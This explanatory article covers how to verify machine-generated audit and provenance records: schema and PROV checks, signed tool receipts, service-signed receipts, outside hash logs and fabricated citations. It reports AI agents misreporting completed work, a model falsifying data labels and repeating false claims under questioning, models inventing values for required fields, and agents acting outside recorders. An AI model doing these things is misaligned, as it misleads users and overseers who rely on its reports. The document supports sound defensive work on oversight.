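# Checking whether machine-generated provenance and audit records are true

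## What a record claims and what a schema check tests

A provenance record is a statement of where a thing came from and what someone did to make it, such as the paperwork that traces a batch of medicine back to its factory. An audit record is a statement of what a system or person did, kept so that others can check it later, such as a bank's log of who approved which payment. Many documents are both. A record's issuer is the person, program or device that makes it and vouches for it.

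People once wrote all such records by hand, but software now does much of the writing. A line of fixed program code that logs the number of passed tests does the same thing on every run, whereas a language model composes an entry from the text in its input. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the records left by AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, and sorts the links in those records by origin. The software that runs the agent can emit a link as the step happens, a person or a model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest and notes that a single record often mixes all three kinds.

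Auditors, regulators, customers and judges rely on records of events they usually didn't witness. Programs also rely on records, and act on them without human oversight. A program needs entries in a predictable form, so engineers write a schema, which lists the fields a record must have, the type of each field and sometimes the permitted values. OpenTelemetry's *Test* conventions, part of an open standard for the data that running software emits, allow six outcomes for a test suite run: success, failure, skipped, aborted, timed out and in progress. A schema check automatically compares a record with its schema, and much of its appeal is that it takes almost no effort.

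### Six questions about one log entry

A software team's log might contain the entry "test suite run, 212 passed, 14:03". A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run one part of a product and compare the result with the expected one. A manager might look at this entry before releasing the product to customers.

A parser checks whether an entry is well formed. The entry might be stored as `{"event": "test suite run", "passed": 212, "time": "14:03"}` in JSON, a common text format built from named fields. The parser stops at a missing quotation mark or bracket, but it would accept `{"colour": "Tuesday"}` because it checks only the grammar.

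A schema check tests whether a record's field names, types and values are permitted. It rejects "lots" as a number of tests and 25:03 as a time, but it has no access to the tests themselves. *Meet the data quality dimensions*, a UK government article, gives the example of a database of eye colours, in which "pale" is an invalid value, while "blue" is valid but wrong for a person with brown eyes. The article calls data accurate only if it reflects reality, and valid if it has the right format, type and range.

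A consistency check compares a record with other entries. Suppose a record lists 212 passing tests from a run at 14:03. If the log also lists 215 tests in the suite and 3 failures, the counts are consistent. If the build is logged as finishing at 14:10, the run can't have tested that build, so one of the two times is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. The check also misses errors that entries share. If one faulty counter fed both the log and the weekly report, their counts will match even though they are wrong.

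An entry has integrity if nobody has changed it since its issuer sealed it, and cryptography is good at checking this. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and if the function is sound, there is no practical way to find a second text with that hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint of the text. Changing 212 to 208 in the entry would produce a completely different hash.

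A hash protects little if the person who edits an entry can also replace its hash. Digital signatures address this with two linked keys. The issuer uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the entry's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that exact entry, but can't produce a signature for a different one. A hash chain also protects the order of a whole log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing one entry breaks the link in the next, and hiding the edit requires recomputing every later hash. Someone who controls the entire log can do this undetected, or cut off the last few entries without breaking any link, unless an outside party already holds a copy of a later hash.

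These protections apply only from the moment a record is sealed. If the logging program wrote that 212 tests passed when only 208 did, the signature protects the wrong number. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign false records. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the standard for signed digital credentials, defines verification as establishing that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, and adds that this "does not imply evaluation of the truth of claims". Many systems lack even these protections. Wang and colleagues found no report of signing, tamper evidence or attestation (a signed statement by an issuer that something is so) in the descriptions of the agent-monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. Anyone relying on such a log has to trust the party that stores it.

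Completeness is harder to check because the check has to find what is missing. *The Government Data Quality Framework* (2020), from the UK's Government Data Quality Hub, gives the example of a school that asks the parents of 300 pupils for emergency telephone numbers and gets 294 back, so the field is 98% complete. The 300 comes from the school roll and couldn't be worked out from the 294 forms. Numbering log entries helps a little, since a jump from 57 to 59 reveals a deletion, but it can't reveal a test run that was never logged. Completeness also doesn't establish accuracy. As the framework notes, the 294 telephone numbers may not all be correct.

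The manager still wants to know whether 212 tests passed at 14:03. Somebody could check the test program's own output, check the activity of the machine that should have run it, or rerun the suite on the same code. Rerunning is the most thorough of these, but it only shows how the code does in the tests today. Even if 212 tests pass today, the suite may not have run at all at 14:03.

### Why a record cannot prove itself

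The entry would still fit the schema if 212 were changed to 208. A better schema would not fix this weakness. Suppose 212 tests pass one afternoon and the program logs 212, while on another afternoon 208 pass but a fault makes the program log 212 anyway. The text of the entry is identical both times, so any check whose only input is that text must return the same result for both. If it accepts the true entry, it also accepts the false one. The same limit applies to a cleverer program, or to an experienced engineer who reads nothing else.

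A check that reads only the record can still show that some claims are false. If an entry lists 212 passes in a suite of 200 tests, the entry is wrong. Some true claims can also be verified from the record alone. If a record gives the prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check. But nearly everything in a provenance or audit record is a claim about an event, such as a run at 14:03, and the record alone can't prove that the event happened.

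An experienced engineer can use her own knowledge to spot implausible entries. She knows that the test suite takes twenty minutes, and would distrust an entry in which it finished in one second. But that knowledge is evidence from outside the record, and because it concerns what usually happens, she can still miss a false entry that is plausible.

A more awkward objection is that the outside evidence generally consists of records too. The test program's output is a file, which could also be wrong. So cross-referencing, the comparison of a record with evidence produced separately from it, can't establish with certainty that the record is true. It does mean that more things must have gone wrong together for a false record to pass. How many more depends on how separate the sources are. Two logs fed by one counter are about as useful as one, because any error in the counter would appear in both.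 The best evidence is an independent attestation, by a party that saw the event and that the subject of the record doesn't control.

### Stronger rules: W3C PROV

If a schema is too weak, better rules might be enough. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV, a family of provenance standards, in 2013. A PROV record is a graph whose nodes are entities (things), activities (processes that take place over time) and agents (whoever bears some responsibility). Its links record relations between them, such as an activity using one entity and generating another. In PROV's terms, the log entry describes the test run as an activity that used the build and generated a test report.

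The basic format leaves room for nonsense. In an early draft, W3C's *ConstraintsRationale*, the working group acknowledged that nothing in the data model "forces such provenance data to be meaningful". Cheney, Missier and colleagues (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, therefore defined when a graph is valid, by which they mean that it represents a consistent history. Their constraints come in four kinds:

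- Uniqueness constraints require statements about one identified thing or event to fit together. An activity can't have two different start times.
- Event ordering constraints put events in a sensible sequence. A thing's generation comes before any use of it, and every use comes before its destruction.
- Impossibility constraints forbid certain patterns outright, such as a thing that is a more specific version of itself.
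- Type constraints work out what each identifier stands for, so that a checker can reject a graph in which one identifier names both an entity and an activity.

To test the ordering, a checker first adds events that the graph implies but doesn't state. It then draws an arrow from each event to every event that can't come before it, and marks the arrow if the second event must be strictly later. The graph is invalid if any loop of arrows includes a marked one. For example, a graph fails if it records the test report as derived from the build and the build as derived from the test report, because each would have to come into existence strictly after the other, which creates a loop of marked arrows. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides built ProvValidator, an online service that tests graphs against these constraints.

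This improves on a schema check, which would pass each of those two statements separately. It will catch swapped identifiers and badly merged logs, but it still misses a surprising number of errors. The ordering rules ignore recorded clock times, because clocks on different systems may disagree. A graph can therefore be valid even if it records that somebody used the report at 14:00 and the test run generated it at 14:03, though software may flag the mismatch as a possible inconsistency. Each named bundle of statements in a document is also checked separately, so the document passes even if one bundle has the report derived from the build and another has the build derived from the report.

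If two statements describe the same report, one with 212 passed tests and the other with 208, the procedure merges them into one statement with both values, and the result is valid. Cheney (2013) explains in *Semantics of the PROV Data Model* that attributes may hold several values, so the two counts don't contradict each other, though he allows that particular applications could add a rule against multiple values. Such a rule would catch the conflict between 212 and 208, but it would not detect a wrong count if that were the only one recorded.

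Cheney also shows that a graph is valid exactly when it has a model, meaning a mathematical structure of things and events in which all the graph's statements hold. A valid graph therefore fits at least one possible history, which need not be the actual one. Someone could document a test run that never took place by listing a build, a run and a report in a sensible order, and the graph would pass. Extra rules would permit fewer histories, but a careful forger, or a program that is good at producing coherent text, could still satisfy them, so no amount of tightening would guarantee that a valid record is true. W3C recommends checking validity but does not require it.

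### How a language model fills an empty field

Errors in code that doesn't change tend to repeat. If a logging program counts skipped tests as passed, it will do so on every run that skips a test. Carefully comparing the log of one such run with the test program's output exposes the fault and suggests how to correct the whole log. Some faults appear only when two processes interfere with each other, but engineers can usually trace a pattern of errors to a line of code.

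A language model that must fill in a field without the relevant information produces a value that suits the surrounding text. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, isolated this effect with inputs that contained no answer. One was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. Usman asked thirteen models the same question about the public reaction and varied only the answer format. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made something up in 2% of trials when it answered in free prose, and in all 40 trials when the format had a required field for the mood of the replies. Ten of the thirteen models made something up in every trial with the required field.

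In a second set of inputs, the models received customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in all 20 trials. For instance, it entered "frustrated" when the ticket showed a high priority and three earlier contacts. The mood field accepted only values from a closed list, so the model couldn't write that the information was unavailable. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field took free text and the model could write that no quotation was available. Making a schema stricter by limiting fields to closed lists can therefore make false entries both more likely and easier to accept.

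Adding "insufficient evidence" to the permitted values reduced GPT-5.5's fabrication rate to zero, but the nine openly downloadable models still fabricated in 60 to 100% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused to fill in the required form about the post and wrote an explanation instead. That is honest, but it looks like a crash to software that expects a completed form, so an operator who wants fewer crashes has a reason to prefer a model that fills in every field. Usman designed these inputs to be unanswerable, so the figures measure what a model does when evidence is missing, not how often it is missing in practice. When the ticket included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models in the study filled in every field correctly.

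Models also produce wrong values when the source contains the right ones. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from encyclopedia text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model overall, met the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of individual values exactly right. Some of that gap comes from strict marking, since "United States" counts as an error where the answer key has "American". The company behind the benchmark also has its own model in the ranking. Still, a good deal of the gap comes from wrong values in records that meet the schema. For example, one model described a "country music artist" as an "American country music artist", an addition that the source text didn't support and no schema check could detect.

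Sometimes operators ask the model to invent values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of data extraction from images, includes a prompt that tells the model to fill any required value it can't find with the schema's default or, if there is none, the first value on the permitted list. OpenTelemetry's list of test outcomes begins with "success", so a model that followed this rule there would log every run of unknown outcome as a success. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026) describes a more careful method, in which a language model fills only the empty fields of a hardware-failure record, using the component type and the fields already present. Even so, unless the system marks the generated values, a later reader can't tell from the record which values are guesses.

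### Five ways a record can fail

The 14:03 entry can be wrong in different ways, and the word "false" doesn't distinguish them. The table shows the same entry with different versions of what happened.

| Fault | What happened | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The suite ran and 208 tests passed | The test program's own output |
| Invented event | No suite ran | Activity logs of the machine that should have run it |
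| Omission | The entry is right, but nobody logged a failed run at 13:40 | A count of runs kept elsewhere |
| Misleading description | 212 passed after someone removed nine failing tests | Last week's list of tests |
| Accurate record of a compromised process | 212 passed, on code that an intruder had altered | Inspection of the code and of the machine that built it |

Wrong values and invented events leave false entries that an investigator can examine, but an omission leaves no entry to start from. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, scores fabricated and omitted values separately for a related reason. A fabricated value may put false information into the next system, while an omitted value loses true information. One partial remedy for omissions in an AI agent's log is the receipt, a signed record of a single action, created by the software that carried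 out the action or the service that received it.

A description can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented example in which an AI research agent reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from a baseline of 52.3. Both scores are correct, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the improvement of 5.8 is meaningless. A reviewer who reruns the new method uses forty minutes of computing time, gets 58.1 again and is reassured. Comparing two lines in the configuration files would have revealed the mismatch in seconds. Qian and Ge attribute such failures to accident, deliberate fabrication or optimisation, in which a system learns to produce whatever its checkers reward. Optimisation can cause them without any intent to deceive, and it is a particular worry when the system under review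 also writes the material that reviewers use to judge it.

If an intruder compromises only the process that a record describes, the record is still accurate. For example, a test log may correctly show that the suite ran at 14:03 and 212 tests passed, even though none of them covered the code the intruder changed. Similarly, a signed build certificate, which records how a piece of software was made and from what source code, can be accurate even when the software is malicious.

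## An AI agent's account of its own actions

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do things such as search a mailbox, run a command or edit a file. A program called the runtime takes each request from the language model, runs the tool and passes the output back. At the end of the job, the model writes the user a message such as "I fixed the bug and ran the test suite, and all 212 tests pass". That message is an audit record that the model writes about its own actions. Many users read nothing else, because a long job can involve hundreds of tool calls and they used an agent to save time.

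Nothing forces an agent's message to match its tool calls. The model writes both as text, so it can report a test run that it never asked the runtime to start. If a checklist requires a security scan, the model can tick the item whether or not a scan took place.

### How often models misreport their work

Before releasing a model, AI companies now measure how accurately it reports its own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes tests of this. In one test, the model does coding tasks, and OpenAI counts how often its final message is misleading about completed actions, access to tools, checks or work still running in the background. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In another, the task would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its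 final message doesn't acknowledge this. Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra.

These ratios can't be converted into an error rate for everyday use, because OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonest reports and left out the standard instructions its own products use to discourage them. Digital Applied (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives absolute rates for two Anthropic models. In a test of code summaries, Fable 5 was dishonest in 4.6% of cases, against 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two companies used different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank their models against each other.

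In a simulation closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use of agents, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the next turn, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover eleven categories of misbehaviour, so only some of them are for false reports, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical low-severity examples.

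Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction, so questioning an agent is not a reliable way to check its account. Apollo also found that at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under test in about half of all samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo doesn't treat the low rates as substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

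The newer models seem to make fewer false claims about their work on average, but to check whether a particular message is true, a user still needs evidence the model didn't write.

### How a tool receipt works

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that takes this evidence from the runtime. The model can only request a tool call. The runtime carries it out, so the runtime can log what happened without relying on anything the model writes. A request to find emails from Alice would go as follows:

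1. The runtime runs the search and computes two hashes, one of the search terms and one of the raw output.
2. It creates a receipt containing an identifier, the tool's name, both hashes, the number of results, a few facts extracted from the output (such as a sender and a subject line), the time and the duration.
3. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access.
4. It gives the model the raw output and the receipt's identifier, with an instruction to label each claim in the reply with its basis and the receipt that supports it.
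5. A verification program compares each claim with the receipt.
6. The user gets the reply with trust ratings, which run from "fully verified" down to "unreliable" and "ungrounded".

The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people can know things. A claim labelled as direct tool output must match the count and the facts in the receipt. A claim that nothing was found requires a receipt with zero results, and a claim credited to a website requires a receipt for fetching that site. For an inference, such as "Alice seems stressed", the program checks that the premises exist (here, that the search returned emails from Alice) but not whether they support the conclusion.

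Suppose the search returns three emails and the model writes, "Alice sent you five emails about the deadline." The program looks up the receipt, checks its signature, and flags the claim because the receipt records three emails, not five. The same count would contradict a claim that Alice sent no emails. If the model had never searched, it would have no receipt to cite, and an invented identifier would match nothing in the runtime's list.

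The words "about the deadline" are harder to check. The receipt might include the subject line "Deadline update" from one email, while the other two emails are about lunch. Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase can go undetected, because a receipt holds counts, hashes and selected facts but not the full output.

Receipts can also expose some omissions. The runtime makes exactly one receipt for each tool call, so if an agent deletes a file without reporting it, no claim in its message will refer to that call's receipt. A person or program still has to look for these unmentioned receipts and decide which matter, because an honest summary of a long job also leaves out most calls.

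The alternative in the paper's title is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, it can show that a particular model produced a particular output. It takes minutes per query, whereas Basu's checks add less than 15 milliseconds. The more basic objection is that the proof doesn't show whether the output is true. A model can run exactly as designed and still falsely report "five emails", and the proof would correctly confirm that the model produced that sentence.

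### Gaps in the signature

The signature on these receipts is weaker than the two-key signatures that protect most signed documents. Basu uses an HMAC, a hash computed from the text and a secret key. The same key creates and checks the signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is fine for someone who runs an agent on her own computer and wants to catch the model's mistakes. But an outside auditor would have to trust the key's holder or get a copy of the key, which would let the auditor forge receipts too.

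Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the paper's formula computes the signature from only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count from 3 to 5, or edit the extracted facts, and the signature would still be valid.

The model can't exploit this gap because it never has access to the stored receipts, but an intruder or a dishonest operator with access could alter them. Anyone who has kept the raw output can still detect the change by hashing the output, checking that the hash matches the signed one, and counting the emails again. Including every field in the signed text would be a better fix and would add almost no overhead.

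### What the benchmark found

To test the system, Basu built 1,800 scenarios, each with a user's request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's reply. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 for each of six error types, and the other 600 were clean. The scenarios were split evenly between English, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Spanish.

| Planted error | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
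| Invented tool call | The reply cites a search that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | "Nothing found", when the search returned three emails | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | The wrong sender or share price | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Five emails instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | "Alice is worried", when no email says so | 82.3% |
| Invented source | A link to a page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

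The two lowest rates have plausible explanations. The program relies partly on the model's own labels to catch an inference presented as fact, so when a model labels a guess as direct tool output, the program has to fall back on a rough comparison. In Basu's experiments, Claude models supplied labels about 92% of the time and openly downloadable models about 85%, and the system treats unlabelled replies as ungrounded. Checking a web source means fetching the page again, which can fail because the site blocks the request or has changed.

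Overall, Basu reports that NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean replies. The best rival method, a classifier trained on features of the reply, caught 68% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The figures are inconsistent. Since every type of error appeared equally often, the overall rate should be the average of the six rates in the table, which is 87.2%, not 91%. Averaging the rates for the four languages gives 90.8%. Both averages cover the same 1,200 scenarios, so they should be identical, but they differ by about 44 scenarios. The results for rival methods have the same problem. Simple pattern matching averages 24.5% across the six types, yet its overall score is 35%, so the discrepancies don't consistently favour NabaOS.

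The individual rates are odd too. With 200 scenarios of each type, 94.2% would mean 188.4 were caught, and none of the other five rates gives a whole number either. Averages over repeated runs could produce such figures, but Basu doesn't describe any repeated runs. It is also unclear why the rate for invented tool calls is below 100%, since that check looks up a receipt that doesn't exist. At least one entry in the reference list is also wrong, crediting AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, to a different group of researchers.

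None of this undermines the mechanism, because a program that compares five with three will find that they differ, whatever the benchmark scores. But the percentages are best read as a rough ranking of how easy each kind of error is to catch. The sole author tested the system on errors planted for the purpose, and real mistakes may be subtler. The benchmark also has no cases where the agent left out something it did, so the claim that receipts expose omissions is untested.

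Even if the reported rates are right, most warnings could be false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20 of 1,000 replies. The system would catch about 18 of those mistakes and wrongly flag about 39 of the 980 correct replies, so roughly two in three warnings would be wrong. Users who notice this may start to ignore the warnings.

The trust ratings have a different weakness. Claims rated "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors came from incorrect tool output. If a faulty mail search returns three of Alice's five emails, the receipt records a count of three, the model writes three, and the user gets a wrong answer with the highest rating. Claims with the lowest rating, "ungrounded", were correct 71.2% of the time. That rating means only that no tool output supports the claim, so a user who discards all such claims will lose a lot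 of correct information.

Some agents' runtimes can't issue receipts because another company's software makes the calls. Basu suggests cross-referencing the results instead, by fetching cited pages again, repeating calculations and comparing important facts with another source. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. It can show that a cited page exists, but not that the agent read it.

### When the operator is the one in doubt

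An agent with write access to its own log can alter it. Moving the log to the runtime prevents the model from altering it, but the operator who runs the agent still controls it. Suppose a travel company runs a booking agent, and a customer asks the agent to request a refund from an airline. The agent reports that it sent the request, but the refund never arrives. The travel company controls the runtime, the signing key and the stored receipts, so its records are weak evidence if the customer suspects the company.

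Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes this objection to runtime receipts and proposes that the service receiving the call should sign instead. In the refund case, the airline would sign. The airline's server takes part in the exchange and the travel company doesn't control that server, so its receipt is an independent attestation.

The proposed protocol, Sello, starts with the authorisation token that the agent presents to the airline's server to prove it has permission to act. The token contains the customer's public encryption key, and a signature on the token prevents the agent from substituting a different key. The server grants or refuses the request, then writes a receipt recording the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the customer can read it, signs it with the airline's key and submits it to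 a public log. The customer can search the log for receipts linked to her token, check the signatures and decrypt the contents.

A dishonest travel company can't forge such a receipt without stealing the airline's key. If someone steals the key, the airline can revoke it, and customers then reject any receipt logged after the revocation. They rely on the log's timestamp because the thief could put any date in the receipt itself. Forged receipts logged before the revocation still pass.

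In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to reach the log over a network. Computing time is therefore hardly an obstacle to adoption, but services have no particular reason to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. Until most airlines issue receipts, a customer can learn nothing from a missing one, because the log would be empty even if the agent were honest.

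A genuine receipt may also leave the dispute unresolved. It contains a hash of the airline's response rather than the response itself, so checking whether the airline offered 300 euros or 500 requires a saved copy of the response, unless the airline added the amount in an optional field. An airline that colludes with the travel company can also sign a false receipt. Figuera responds that a real action often involves several services, so an event that only one of them confirms should arouse suspicion. This helps more with a trip that involves an airline, a hotel and a bank than with a single refund request.

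The log can also omit receipts from its results. If it holds twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all ten pass every check, and the customer has no sign that the others exist. She could download the whole log and search it herself, or have services submit receipts to several independent logs. Either method makes hiding a receipt harder but takes more work.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other schemes for agent receipts and marks all seven as lacking a signature by the receiving service. That seems too harsh on Signet, since the paper says Signet's server signs its responses with its own key. In most of the others, the signer is the agent's platform or a gateway that the operator runs.

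### Hashes in an outside log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that publishes hashes of the operator's log where the operator can't change them, to help settle disputes about whether someone rewrote the log after things went wrong. It intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight parts, including the action the model proposed, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Recording the proposal separately from the command lets accident investigators tell a bad decision by the model from a fault in the software that carried it out. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers forbid customers to log it.

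The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and closes a batch after, say, every 100 entries. It then builds a Merkle tree by combining the batch's hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The recorder hashes this together with the previous batch's final hash and publishes the new hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Someone who has an entry and a few of the intermediate hashes can confirm that the entry belonged to the published batch without the rest of the log.

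Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only changes to the final entry, which the batch hashes caught. The most important test for detecting a dishonest operator used alternative versions of the log in which every link was valid. Only comparison with the published hashes exposed these, and it did so all ten times.

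Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs an estimated $2.30 on one of the low-cost networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. The same job on Ethereum itself would cost about $6,900. An intruder can rewrite an entry until its batch closes, which takes up to 100 seconds at one event per second. Smaller batches shorten that period but cost more.

Publication doesn't make an entry true, since nobody who maintains the blockchain saw the agent act. Bindschaedler and colleagues make no guarantees about entries written after an intruder takes full control of the machine, since the intruder can then feed the recorder any data. The operator may also lose the original entries or refuse to hand them over. The hash then proves that a log existed but doesn't reveal its contents.

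The three approaches protect against different people:

| Who vouches for the record | What becomes harder | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's runtime (Basu) | A model misreporting its calls or their results | A dishonest operator; errors in the tool's output |
| The service that received the call (Figuera) | An agent or operator inventing or altering a call | Collusion; services that issue no receipts; logs that return only some of them |
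| An outside log that holds hashes (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Anyone rewriting old entries | Entries that were false when written; lost or withheld originals |

Signed receipts and published hashes work better together. If the airline has signed a receipt for a cancellation and the travel company's log has no such entry, the customer has found an omission that neither record would reveal alone. Published hashes would then stop the company from adding the entry and claiming it had always been there.

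### Actions that never reach the recorder

All of these methods depend on the action passing through a point that records it. A coding agent might write a short program and ask the runtime to run it, and the runtime would issue a receipt for that one call. If the program then deleted forty files, none of the deletions would have a receipt, because the program didn't make them through the runtime. An agent that finds a stored password and connects directly to a database may also leave no trace in the recorder.

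Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their goals. Their published hashes reveal a missing batch, but not an action that bypasses the recorder, because the numbering continues without a gap. Receipts from services fail in a similar way. Figuera points out that an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted without calling any participating service.

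One possible improvement is to run the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it is running. An outsider could then confirm that the gateway was the published version, with recording switched on. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and note that someone might still steal the signing key or find a route around the gateway. Figuera suggests having designated services issue receipts at regular intervals, so that a gap stands out. A gap might show that something was wrong, but not what the agent did during it.

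The practical remedy is to limit what an agent can do outside the recorded route. An agent can take far fewer unrecorded actions if it can reach the network only through the gateway and holds no passwords of its own. But people want agents to run arbitrary programs, and each restriction makes an agent less useful. An operator who can't accept the restrictions needs evidence from other sources, such as the database's own log or lists of the files on the disk before and after the job.

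### Draft standards and the EU AI Act

Agents from different companies keep different kinds of logs, so comparing the logs takes a lot of work. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's draft with no official standing, and the March 2026 version was due to expire that September.

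The draft requires eleven fields in each record, including the time, the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. A checker recomputes the hashes and confirms that no record has an earlier time than the one before it. To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of a tool's input and output instead of the contents. An auditor who wants to know how many emails a search returned would therefore need the original output from another source.

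Several of the draft's rules allow a record to be well formed but false. The outcome must be success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated, so an agent that doesn't know how an action ended has no accurate value to choose. Usman's experiments with required fields suggest that many models would choose one of the listed values anyway. Optional fields for decisions include the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered, both of which seem hard for an outsider to check. Signatures are also optional, and the signing key belongs to the agent. A signature can therefore show which agent issued a record, but not that anyone else confirmed its contents.

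Sharif also requires a "trust level" from L0 to L4, which describes how thoroughly the agent and the other party have verified each other's identities. The level could easily mislead a hurried reader, because a record at L4, the highest, can be just as false as one at L0.

Figuera describes two rival drafts, by Farley and by Michalak. Both specify records signed, typically, by a proxy or gateway that the agent's operator controls. Michalak's draft also has the records submitted to an outside log. Neither draft has the receiving service sign, so the records would settle the customer's dispute with the travel company only if she already trusted the company's equipment.

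Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act. That article covers high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and some policing. These systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to let the organisations using it monitor its operation. The draft also says Article 12 includes a duty to follow recognised standards, but that wording comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the final article.

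Article 12 is about the ability to keep logs and sets only modest requirements for their reliability. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering. It also doesn't require a signature from the service that received a call, so a company could probably satisfy its wording with a log that the company alone writes and stores.

It is uncertain when companies must comply with Article 12. Sharif, writing in March 2026, said the Act would apply in full on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems.

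## References and results in AI-written research

A reference in a research paper is a provenance record, because it identifies the earlier work that a claim came from. A reported result is an audit record, because it describes what the researchers did and measured in an experiment. Language models now help write many papers, and some systems, often called AI scientists, plan experiments, run them and write the paper without human help. Peer reviewers, the outside experts who judge a paper before publication, usually see only the finished text.

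### Three tests for a reference

Suppose a medical paper states that evening walks halve the risk of relapse and cites a 2021 trial by Okafor and Lind. The reference is sound only if the trial exists, the citation gives the correct authors, title, journal and year, and the trial found what the paper claims.

A registry lookup usually settles whether a cited work exists. Crossref, for example, records the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to articles, and PubMed indexes medical research. A match is good evidence that a work is real, but a missing entry is weaker evidence that it is fabricated, because registries omit many books, reports and small journals. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore recommends that a person look at every flagged reference before anyone rejects it. This can remove most of the flags, as in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026),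 a study of papers on computing education, where a cautious manual check reduced 464 candidates to 30 confirmed fabrications.

Asking a language model whether a citation is valid is a poor substitute for looking it up. In *GhostCite* (2026), models answered correctly 38% of the time on average, and most did worse than random guessing.

The same lookup verifies most of a reference's details, as long as the checker compares every field with a single registry entry. One of the 30 confirmed fabricated references in the computing education papers had a real title and the correct venue, but every author was wrong. The listed authors were all prominent in the field, so searching for the title or any of the names would have found something real.

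No registry can show whether the trial found that evening walks halve the risk of relapse. Somebody has to read it.

### The scan of NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers in the 2025 programme of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The software searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags any that it can't find or that only partly match a real work. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references that the company's staff confirmed by hand. They come from 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, and at least three reviewers had passed each paper.

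Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their main fault. Sixty-six were entirely invented, and another 27 mixed real and invented details. One reference credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with a paper called "DeepFM" at a 2015 conference. The title comes from one real paper and the authors, venue and year from another, so a program that checked each field separately would pass all of them.

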